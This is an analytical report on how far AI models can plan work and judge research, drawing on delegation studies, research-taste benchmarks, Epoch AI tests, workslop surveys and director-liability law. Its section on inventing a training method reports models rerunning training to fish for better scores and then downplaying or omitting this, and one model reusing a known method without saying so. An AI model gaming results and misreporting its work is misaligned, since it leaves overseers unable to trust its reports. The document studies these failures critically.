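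People who knew more about their task succeeded more often with Claude. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice ended in verified success, such as code that passed its tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users who seemed to have intermediate knowledge or better. The relevant knowledge was of the problem. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never programmed in Python but can tell Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce. However, models inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a user who writes clear instructions may be rated higher on both.

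Anthropic left out sessions that ran without a person taking part, which make up a substantial share of use. People presumably make fewer decisions during those sessions, so the human share of planning across all use is probably below 70%.

### What laboratory staff keep for themselves

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the company's staff divided work with Claude in August 2025, when its best models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They gave Claude tasks that were dull, self-contained, unimportant or easy to check. They consistently kept strategic thinking for themselves, along with design decisions that called for "taste" or knowledge of the organisation. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

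Claude's poor judgement was only one reason for this. One employee described a "cold start problem". Claude lacked the employee's detailed knowledge of how the team's code worked, and explaining it would have taken longer than doing the job. Better records might reduce this lack of context. A security engineer gave an example of poor judgement, describing a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a very talented junior, with a flaw that only someone experienced would have seen.

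Many interviewees called the boundary a "moving target". In the six months before the study, designing and planning code rose from 1% to 10% of the staff's Claude Code use. One engineer compared this to using Google Maps, at first only on unfamiliar routes and eventually on the daily commute.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its products and systems. Claude also succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended programming tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded. The essay compares these tasks with the stages of an engineer's career. A new engineer fixes a broken button, a more experienced one finds out why the network slows down under load, and the most senior decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude could do much of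 the work at the first two stages. Writing a roadmap belongs to the third, and Anthropic reported that large gaps remained in Claude's ability to choose goals.

Anthropic wrote in the essay that people still set direction, though this may be a single-digit share of all the work. The Decoder, a technology news site, nearly reversed the meaning by summarising the essay as saying that people are responsible for only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction.

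Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, Claude's share of the company's code was in the low single digits. Little more than a year later, it had passed 80%. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and its engineers still direct and review the work. But such a fast rise suggests that any description of the limits of delegation will soon be out of date. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's staff also delegate widely, using GPT-5.6 Sol for everything from debugging to running experiments, and that the model trained a smaller one, Luna, by itself from a fairly vague request.

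Carrying out work now takes less effort at Anthropic, and staff use Claude to produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Deciding which to drop has therefore become more important.

### Choosing between research proposals

Researchers call the ability to make such choices research taste. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a part of it that closely resembles choosing between technical proposals. Models read two AI safety research proposals and predicted which one an experienced researcher would prefer. The study started from a fellowship programme whose typical proposal is about 700 words long and commits one or two people for four months, with up to $15,000 a month for computing.

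Baig and colleagues built the test in stages:

1. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of 93 proposals by human researchers and had it work out what question might have prompted each one. After discarding poor questions and adding some of their own, they had 45.
2. Opus 4.6 wrote 135 new proposals in answer to those questions.
3. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. Four people scored each proposal.
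4. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
5. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They allowed no proposal to appear in more than ten pairs, which left 92.

They then estimated that another expert would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time, based on the scores of researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first expert. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the chosen answer 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41%. Guessing would average 50%, and with 92 pairs it would score between 40% and 60% most of the time. Fable 5 was therefore only just distinguishable from guessing, though its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer. All the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored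 within the range expected from guessing.

Part of the problem is that models pay too much attention to the question. The researchers and the models had the same instructions to judge a proposal's quality and not dwell on how well it answered the question that prompted it. But when two proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that how well the proposals answered it had driven 42% of their predictions. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points, although only 18 of the pairs shared a question. This habit could seriously damage a plan. If the payments firm's head of engineering asks which proposal would split the service fastest, a model may prefer a neat answer to a proposal showing that the service doesn't need splitting.

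When the researchers first scored the proposals alone, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The human score of 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because somebody felt sure and saw a large difference. So models miss differences on which confident experts mostly agree, but on closer calls the experts hardly agree either. Some of their disagreements came from misreading a proposal. More came from different expectations about what would work, or from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which more careful reading can't settle.

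No one knows which of the proposals would have led to good research. The test compares models with ten people's opinions, so it has the same weakness as investors' ratings of business plans. A model with better taste than the researchers would also score badly. But better taste seems unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores, because a good judge's predictions wouldn't depend on the order of the proposals, and reversing the order changed the probabilities many models gave by up to 25 percentage points.

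Anthropic tested models on smaller choices, using 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction while working with Claude. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. In November 2025 the best model won 51% of these comparisons, and by April 2026 a newer one won 64%.

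But in all of these cases, the person had chosen badly. In another 127 cases, where the person's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both rates held generally, a model would beat a researcher on average only when about two thirds of the researcher's steps were weak. The judge also had information about how the person's choice had turned out, whereas nobody had tried the model's. This probably favors the model in the first set of cases and the person in the second.

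### Improving a score that someone else has chosen

Models do much better when people have already defined success as a number. In April 2026 Anthropic published a test of this on an open question in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The test measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and a team of Claude agents closed 97%. The agents designed every experiment themselves, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not carry over cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

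These agents may have succeeded by trying more things than people could. Sherburn tested whether they also choose experiments well, by measuring how much computing each researcher needed. Sherburn chose eight open-ended AI research problems for the test. A model acts as the researcher and decides what to try, while a separate agent writes all the code, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. The work stops after 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the computing counts as having twice the expert's taste in experiments.

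Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, scored 2.3 on this measure, meaning that it needed about 43% as much computing as the best expert attempt on each problem, from a pool of 24 people. Running it also cost about a thirtieth as much as the average expert. There were only eight problems, so the score is uncertain and could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37.

This is strong evidence against the claim that models only carry out people's ideas, because choosing the next experiment with incomplete results and a limited budget requires judgment. The results of that choice arrive within hours.

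How fast models are improving at AI research depends on the measure. Measured by the computing they save, the best models have doubled their performance about every three months since December 2025. But measured by their final scores in the same test, they have doubled it only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models are quickly getting better at AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

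### Inventing a new method

Having a fixed score to aim for does not guarantee that a model will succeed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a way of training other models. People had recently published a good method called SDPO, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had finished training too early to know of it and had no internet access during the test. Each received a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips.

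Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also made training much slower. Owen and Bye lowered the figure to 15% after accounting for the slowdown and counting only the gain from the method itself. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

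Both models then overstated their success. They repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better result. Both acknowledged in their working notes that this would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. In their reports, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol did not mention them at all. A manager reading either report would have had to examine the run records to learn that the method was useless.

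SDPO was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still didn't fully match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after some disappointing experiments. Coming up with the idea was therefore only part of the difficulty.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, found a similar lack of invention in August 2026, when it had agents improve performance on a fixed measure without internet access. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how carefully they interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method. The techniques behind the best results all resembled published ones.

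### Work that has no single score

In Kirgis and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), the agents had to decide for themselves what a good result would look like. They spent six days on each of two questions that other researchers had answered in papers not yet published. They completed all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. High Learning Rate's *Research Agents Miss the Research* (2026) attributes the failure to poor judgement, reluctance to backtrack and ignorance of the standard for a publishable paper.

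Two projects are a tiny sample, and authors who have already answered a question themselves may be hard to please. Still, the rejections were clear, and a second model using different software failed in the same ways. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes that the researchers recorded their predictions beforehand, which makes it harder to reinterpret the results afterwards.

Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's everyday work, which includes planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the organisation judged the models by the standards it applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the standards on average. However, a manager would have sent back every piece of work, and the models may have met the easier standards, so the 65% doesn't mean they are two thirds of the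 way to doing the job.

The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra set too short an output limit for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as an important discovery about the models, so any project planned around it would have been based on a set-up error.

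The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capability. None met the standard for an employee. But Epoch does hand over a task once models do it well enough. It dropped basic chart-making from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Hong and colleagues say Epoch has since partly automated that work.

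### Whether checkable outcomes explain the difference

Most of these results fit the explanation that models do well on tasks where the outcome can be checked and rewarded in training. Developers can have a model attempt a programming problem thousands of times and reinforce the attempts that pass the tests. They can't do this for a choice between two research programmes whose value won't be clear for five years, if ever. The explanation also fits AI's recent successes in mathematics, where a program can check a proof.

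Such training may have a side effect. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader would reward. This is a reviewer's opinion, but it resembles Epoch's test, in which models optimized for a number instead of the improvement it was supposed to measure.

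The best support comes from comparing the two tests of research taste. A model beat the experts in Sherburn's test, which had a fixed problem and a score. In Baig and colleagues' test, expert opinion was the only standard, and the best model did barely better than chance. Missing documents can't explain that result, because the researchers and the models read the same proposals. But the researchers also had years of experience, some of which may never have been written down.

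The comparison is imperfect, however, because Sherburn's models could run experiments and learn from the results, whereas Baig and colleagues' models had to decide after reading two short texts. A checkable outcome can teach a model good judgement during training or let it discard bad ideas during the work. If it helps mainly during the work, a firm can get better plans by giving an agent something to measure, even in a field that no developer has trained it for, but if it helps mainly in training, the firm has to wait for a better model. Researchers could test which matters more by having models choose one experiment from a list without running any, then comparing their choices with the measured results.

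Epoch's test of inventing a training method fits the explanation least well. The models had a clear score and plenty of computing power but still failed. Several of the newest models also failed at running the simulated battery company, even though its profits were easy to see. A defender can reply that the training score was noisy and slow to obtain, since every measurement took a training run, and that few developers reward models for inventing methods. Both points are reasonable, but if defenders can attribute every failure to an outcome that wasn't checkable enough, no result could count against the explanation. They need to say in advance how cheap, fast and reliable a measurement has to be.

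There are also signs that models can improve at tasks whose results can't be checked. Anthropic points out that they have learned to explain why a joke is funny, although such an explanation can't be verified like a proof. It suspects that research taste may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire. However, most people can recognize a good explanation of a joke, so developers can reward a model for the explanations people like. Good judges of research proposals are scarcer and, as the 53% agreement shows, often disagree.

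It would count heavily against the explanation if newer models started matching experts' choices between proposals without any training on such choices, or if models kept failing at a task with a reliable, easy-to-compute score after developers had rewarded success at it for a year or two. It would also count against the explanation if developers trained a model on thousands of experts' choices and it got no better at judging new proposals, because the obstacle would then be something other than a missing reward. Baig and colleagues offer their benchmark as a way to test this kind of training, though with 92 pairs it could detect only a large improvement.

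## Understanding, trust and responsibility in a team

Suppose a model writes the payments firm an excellent plan: retire the little-used feature that causes most of the failures, leave the large customer's connection alone, and avoid any spending that the budget freeze would block. The firm could still be worse off than if its own staff had worked out the same plan. The staff might not understand it well enough to change it when something unexpected happened. Their colleagues couldn't easily tell whether anyone had checked it, and if it failed, it might be unclear who was responsible.

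### What people remember of AI-assisted work

People who start a task with a model seem to take in less of the material. In the civic-question experiment by Zhi and colleagues, people given 30 minutes scored about a third lower on a memory test if they could use a model throughout than if they had none (2.03 against 2.99 on average). People who worked alone scored 42% higher with 30 minutes than with 10, but the extra time barely helped those who had the model from the start. With 10 minutes, the groups did not differ significantly.

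A better-known study from the MIT Media Lab supports the same conclusion. Most participants who wrote essays with ChatGPT could not quote from them just afterwards, according to *Hachette’s CEO says AI shortcuts are creating a ‘worse C-suite'* (Birchall, 2026). The study had only 54 participants, and someone who can't quote a sentence may still understand the argument.

*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to office planning. In it, 297 people wrote two briefs with GPT-5.3, one on whether a city should give its employees a four-day week and one on how a client should introduce hybrid work. For the first brief, about half used an ordinary chat window. The others began by filling in panels, where they stated their message, reader and the result they wanted, and then chose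 how to break the task down. Everyone wrote the second brief in the ordinary window.

Three days later, the researchers asked what each brief had been about. In the ordinary-chat group, 45.6% could name the topic of the first brief and 38.0% the topic of the second, even though the researchers gave credit for naming the two topics in the wrong order. Among people who had used the panels, 64.6% could name the first topic and 54.4% the second.

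A surprising number of people forgot the subject of something they had just written, but they were online workers paid to write about somebody else's city and somebody else's client. A manager is unlikely to forget what her own roadmap is about. Only 159 people answered the follow-up questions, and the estimate is very imprecise. The panels might have multiplied the odds of remembering the first topic by as little as 1.2 or as much as 21. Everyone used AI, so the experiment can't show whether AI itself harmed memory. It does suggest that people stay more involved if they have to state their purpose before the model drafts anything.

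The panel group did not enjoy the process, although human raters scored its briefs about 0.4 points higher on a four-point scale. The group rated the AI as less helpful and took 28 minutes over the first brief instead of 16. On the second brief, 119 of the 297 participants mostly pasted in the assignment's wording as their instructions to the model, despite a bonus for the best work. If a firm lets its staff pick whichever tool feels easiest, they may therefore pick the one that involves them least.

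How people use a model probably matters more than whether they use one. Kewenig and colleagues cite a study by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who handed whole tasks to AI lost understanding of the concepts involved, while some other ways of working with AI preserved it. They also cite a study by Lira and colleagues in which people who practised writing cover letters with AI-written examples put in less effort than others but later wrote better letters without help. Kewenig and colleagues warn that it is too early for an overall verdict, because methods differ and journals prefer striking results.

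None of these experiments followed a team that had to carry out a plan, which is when understanding would matter most. An advocate of model authorship can also reply, reasonably, that a firm able to produce a plan in minutes can produce another as soon as conditions change, but somebody has to notice the change. If the plan to retire the feature assumes that no important customer uses it, an engineer who knows this will see why a complaint from such a customer matters. An engineer who knows only the instruction to retire the feature may pass the complaint to customer support and carry on. The plan could list its assumptions, and an agent could watch the firm's records for anything that contradicts them. The agent would catch a complaint sent by email but miss one made in a phone call to the head of sales.

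### Documents as evidence of thought

Steve Huynh, who worked at Amazon for almost 20 years, argues in *On the Death of Amazon's Writing Culture* (2026) that a long memo no longer shows that its author has thought about anything. When he was there, everyone spent the first half-hour of a meeting silently reading the presenter's six pages and writing notes in the margins, so nobody could hold the meeting until the ideas were on paper and coherent. In a recent meeting, a principal product manager began presenting his own six-page document, and within two minutes the whole room could see that he was reading it for the first time. Nobody spoke up, because he was the most senior person there.

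Huynh heard about that meeting from someone who was there. He also reports that a senior engineer now marks documents "AI;DR", for "AI; didn't read", and that Amazon staff use AI both to write performance reviews and to summarise them. He describes the old culture from his own experience but relies on other people's accounts for the new one. He also sells career coaching to the kind of people who send him these stories. A few anecdotes can't show how common such scenes are in a company as large as Amazon.

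His explanation of the damage doesn't depend on how common they are. A polished memo was useful evidence because it was hard to produce without thinking. Suppose half of all proposals come from people who have thought the problem through, and 90% of these people can write a polished memo but only 10% of the others can. A reader who receives a polished memo can be 90% sure that its author has done the thinking. If a model lets everyone produce one, she can be only 50% sure, the same as before she opened it. The people who did the thinking lose most, because their memos now look like everyone else's.

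Some workers have responded by faking other signs of effort. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) describes someone who had moved from manual work into administration and added a grammatical error to AI-written reports before sending them to colleagues, so that the reports would look human-written.

 A reader can't rely on typos either, then.

Understanding is harder to fake when answering questions. ComplexDiscovery's *The great prompter has a plan for everything*, an article written with AI assistance by its own account, suggests asking the author to defend the plan's three riskiest assumptions with the document closed. The questioner can then change one detail, such as a delivery date or the size of the team, and see whether the author can reason about the change. At the payments firm, a director might ask what happens if the experienced engineer leaves in March instead of June. This test favours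 people who are good at answering on the spot, and an author could rehearse for it with a model. But an author who rehearsed until she could answer such questions would have learned the plan, which is most of what the director wants.

Huynh doesn't want people to write everything themselves. He thinks a model can write a status update or meeting notes better than any person. He also approves of teams that write no design documents at all, provided their software tests every change and reverses bad ones within minutes. He borrows Bezos's distinction between decisions a company can easily undo and those it can't, and wants slow, deliberate thought only for the second kind. The payments firm could switch the feature off for a week and see who complained, which would need little writing. A three-year contract with the vendor would be much harder to reverse.

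### Work that moves from writer to reader

Workslop is AI-made work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to do the real work. The coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online about it in September 2025. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports that 40% had received some in the previous month, and that each case took about two hours to deal with. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* adds that 53% admitted to sending it at least sometimes.

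BetterUp advertises its own product beside these figures, so it benefits if the problem looks large. It estimates that workslop costs a company of 10,000 people about $9 million a year, based on $186 a month for each of the 40% of staff who receive it. But a BetterUp researcher told AB magazine that the two hours are only about 20 minutes more than if the sender had not used AI. If so, AI accounts for about a sixth of the cost, or roughly $1.5 million, before subtracting any time the senders saved. All these figures also rest on workers' own estimates.

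The survey also found that workslop damages trust. ComplexDiscovery reports that 42% of recipients thought the sender less trustworthy afterwards, and a third were less inclined to work with that person again. However, workslop lacks substance by definition, so the survey provides little evidence of how people would react to a good plan that a model had written. People presumably also think less of colleagues who send them bad work written by hand. As Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) points out, employees produced plenty of poor memos and slides before AI.

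AI lets people send more without effort. *Your Claude Wrote a Spec. My Claude TLDR'd It*, an essay by a software developer, describes a tool for support staff that had to issue credit card refunds. The company's data systems needed each refund in a particular format to match it to the original purchase. Claude invented a different format on page 12 of a 20-page plan. The developer had skimmed the plan before sharing it and nobody else questioned the format, so the team submitted test refunds that the data team later had to clean up. The developer now refuses to send anything too long for them to read carefully first.

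If the plan had been two pages long, a reviewer might well have caught the mistake. In *How I Use AI Without Outsourcing the Thinking*, Yoskovitz (2026) reports that every brief in one AI-assisted client project opened with a section called "How to read this document". He argues that when writing took effort, writers had to decide what mattered, and that they now leave that decision to readers.

Using a model to write a plan can easily take up more of the team's time than it saves. Suppose that a model saves the head of engineering five hours, but her plan is 20 pages long instead of five, and each of 12 colleagues needs an extra half-hour to read it. Together they spend six extra hours reading, one more than she saved. If she sends it to only two people, the firm still saves four hours, so whether the longer plan is worthwhile depends on how many people have to read it.

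Extra reading can also be worth the effort. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), people used a case file to prepare for a professional task. AI improved the quality of their preparation but did not make it feel easier. Those who received a complete AI analysis at the start reported the most effort and found the work more demanding than those who built up an analysis by choosing which questions to pursue.

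Readers can also have their own model summarise a long plan. This saves time if the plan is sound, but a summary of the refund plan would probably have left out the format on page 12, because nothing in the text marked it as doubtful. Meeting summaries can also weaken a team's knowledge. A project lead in *The Fabricated Front* complained that an AI note-taker left out who was responsible for some tasks and invented other tasks from passing remarks. When people skip meetings because they expect to read the notes, fewer of them can correct such errors, and the notes may later become part of the context for a plan.

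### Who answers for the advice

A client that hires an adviser can hold that adviser responsible for mistakes. Australia's employment department hired Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, under a contract worth about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte's report was full of AI-generated errors, including an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to nonexistent academic papers. Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000, about 22% of the original contract value. The department published a corrected version and said that the review's substance had not changed.

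When a journalist first raised the errors in Deloitte's report, a deputy secretary at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations emailed the firm to ask for a response and an assurance by the end of the day. If the department's own staff had generated the report with a chatbot, she would have had no outside firm to write to and no fee to recover. Deloitte's responsibility for the report determined who had to explain the errors and who paid for them, but it did not prevent them.

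Company directors face a stricter version of this problem, because the law lets them rely on other people's advice only under certain conditions. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, section 141(e) of the General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. It also covers advice from anyone else, if the directors reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expertise and the company chose the person with reasonable care. In Australia, section 189 of the Corporations Act 2001 presumes that a director's reliance was reasonable if the advice came from a competent employee, a professional adviser or expert, another director or a board committee. The director must also have acted in good faith and assessed the advice independently.

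Neither section lists software as an adviser, and a model is not a person in law, so a director who relied directly on a model's advice would probably fall outside both protections. The director would then have to defend the decision under the ordinary duty of care, but would not automatically be liable.

In practice, an employee will usually ask the model and then present the result to the board. The directors are then relying on the employee, which both laws allow, but the employee has to know what the report says. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union had approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, based largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected their argument that they had relied on his report, partly because he knew little about the agreement he was presenting. By the same reasoning, directors would get little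 protection from relying on a manager who had not read the model's plan before presenting it.

An Australian court went further in *ASIC v Healey* (2011). Directors of the Centro property group had approved accounts that classed more than A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Their staff and auditors had also missed the error. The court still found that the directors had breached their duties, because they should have read the accounts themselves and applied what they already knew about the company's debts.

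These cases concern the sale of one company and the annual accounts of another, and most roadmaps and technical proposals never reach a board. Delaware has also let companies exempt their directors from damages for mere carelessness since 1986, so the financial risk there is smaller than the Trans Union case suggests. But both courts looked at how the directors had informed themselves, and a good plan from a model doesn't show that the directors using it have informed themselves. Neither law stops directors from also consulting a model, and asking one to find faults in a proposal could help them make the independent assessment that Australian law expects.

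### Rules that make authors vouch for a text

Online forums and academic conferences have had to decide what authors must do before publishing AI-assisted text under their names. The discussion forum LessWrong at first required authors to vouch for everything they posted and to leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand. It also suggested spending at least one minute per 50 words, or an hour for a 3,000-word plan. An AI agent could contribute, but in nearly all cases the primary author had to be a person with an existing account. LessWrong has since replaced most of these rules but kept the one for agents.

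Under the newer policy, text that a model wrote or substantially edited must go in a labelled block, even if a person revised it afterwards. Authors may still use a model for research, as long as they write up the results in their own words. LessWrong explains that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author believes. A reader who asks why the author is so confident of a claim isn't helped by hearing that a model wrote the sentence and that the author isn't confident after all.

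One user suggested that authors could state that they stood by a text as if they had written it themselves. A moderator replied that people, including many experienced users, are surprisingly bad at judging whether this is true of them. A study by Zindulka and colleagues, cited by Kewenig and colleagues, offers some experimental support for this. People developed ideas with and without AI, and a week later they often misremembered which ideas had come from the AI. Mistakes increased most when people had mixed their own work with the model's. A manager who signs a plan in good faith may therefore be wrong about how much of it she thought through.

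The EA Forum (2026) had similar trouble when it relied on authors to disclose their use of AI. Some disclosed uses that didn't matter, while others stated that they had substantially edited and endorsed posts that had plainly taken little effort. In July 2026 the Forum began trying automatic labels from a program that detects AI writing, but such a program can't detect whether anyone thought about the content. Yoskovitz makes this point about the invisible marks that Anthropic adds to Claude's output, which are the same for a long report generated from a one-line request and for a paragraph that he wrote himself and asked Claude to tighten.

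Two computer science conferences now allow AI text but hold people responsible for it. In *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announced that FAccT would drop its ban on AI-generated text. Authors must disclose substantial uses of AI and take full responsibility for the work. STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, also requires evidence that authors understand their work.

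STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. This is the clearest case of the worry that good work can still lack something, because a proof can be entirely correct even if its author can't explain it. The organisers want attendees to learn from one another, which they can't do if speakers can't answer basic questions about their own papers.

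For 2027, STOC requires every listed author to be human and limits each to five submissions. Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one author appears and explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare the slides but require them to give the talk themselves. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

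Despite the rules, STOC lists 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years and an expected 1,200 to 1,600. There might have been even more without the rules, and the organisers won't know whether the videos helped until they have chosen the papers and heard the talks. A firm could try something similar for a few important plans by having the author explain each one for ten minutes without notes. This would be much less work than a STOC video, and colleagues could interrupt with questions.

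### Ghostwriters, staff and consultants

Executives have long signed documents that other people wrote. David Meadvin, a former speechwriter in the US Senate, told Birchall that junior staff have written news summaries for their bosses "since the beginning of time". On this view, a manager who signs a plan written by a model is following the same practice.

Signing a plan written by a language model is like signing one written by a consultant in two ways. Shareholders and employees expect a chief executive to stand by a strategy, and few of them care who wrote it. An executive who signs a plan without reading it also understands it no better if a consultant wrote it than if a model did, so anyone who objects to signing a model's plan unread should object to doing the same with a consultant's.

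The comparison fails when the writer works for the firm. If an engineer writes the plan for her boss, at least one person in the firm understands it. She can explain why the feature has to be removed before anything else changes, and she will recognise a problem that undermines the plan. A model can also answer questions about its plan, but in a new session it has only the information in its context. It may then give a plausible reason that played no part in the original recommendation. Saving the first session would help if it contains the reasons.

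Consultants fall in between. They understand the plan while they are writing it, but they take much of that understanding with them when they leave. A firm that depends on them may lose little by using a model instead, since the model will still be available next year. But it would lose the consultants' liability for bad work and their interviews with staff, who may tell a visitor things they would never write down.

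Staff also learn to make decisions by writing plans for other people. Natalie Sutton, a communications consultant whom Birchall interviewed, worries about a generation of executives "who can approve a message but can't build one". She offers no data, and people also learn by criticising drafts, including a model's. But if a model writes all the payments firm's proposals, the engineer who becomes head of engineering in ten years may never have had to choose between three bad options and defend the choice. The firm could give junior engineers that practice by having them write the diagnosis and answer the directors' questions while a model drafts the rest. The firm would then save much less time than it might expect from a tool that writes a plan in minutes.
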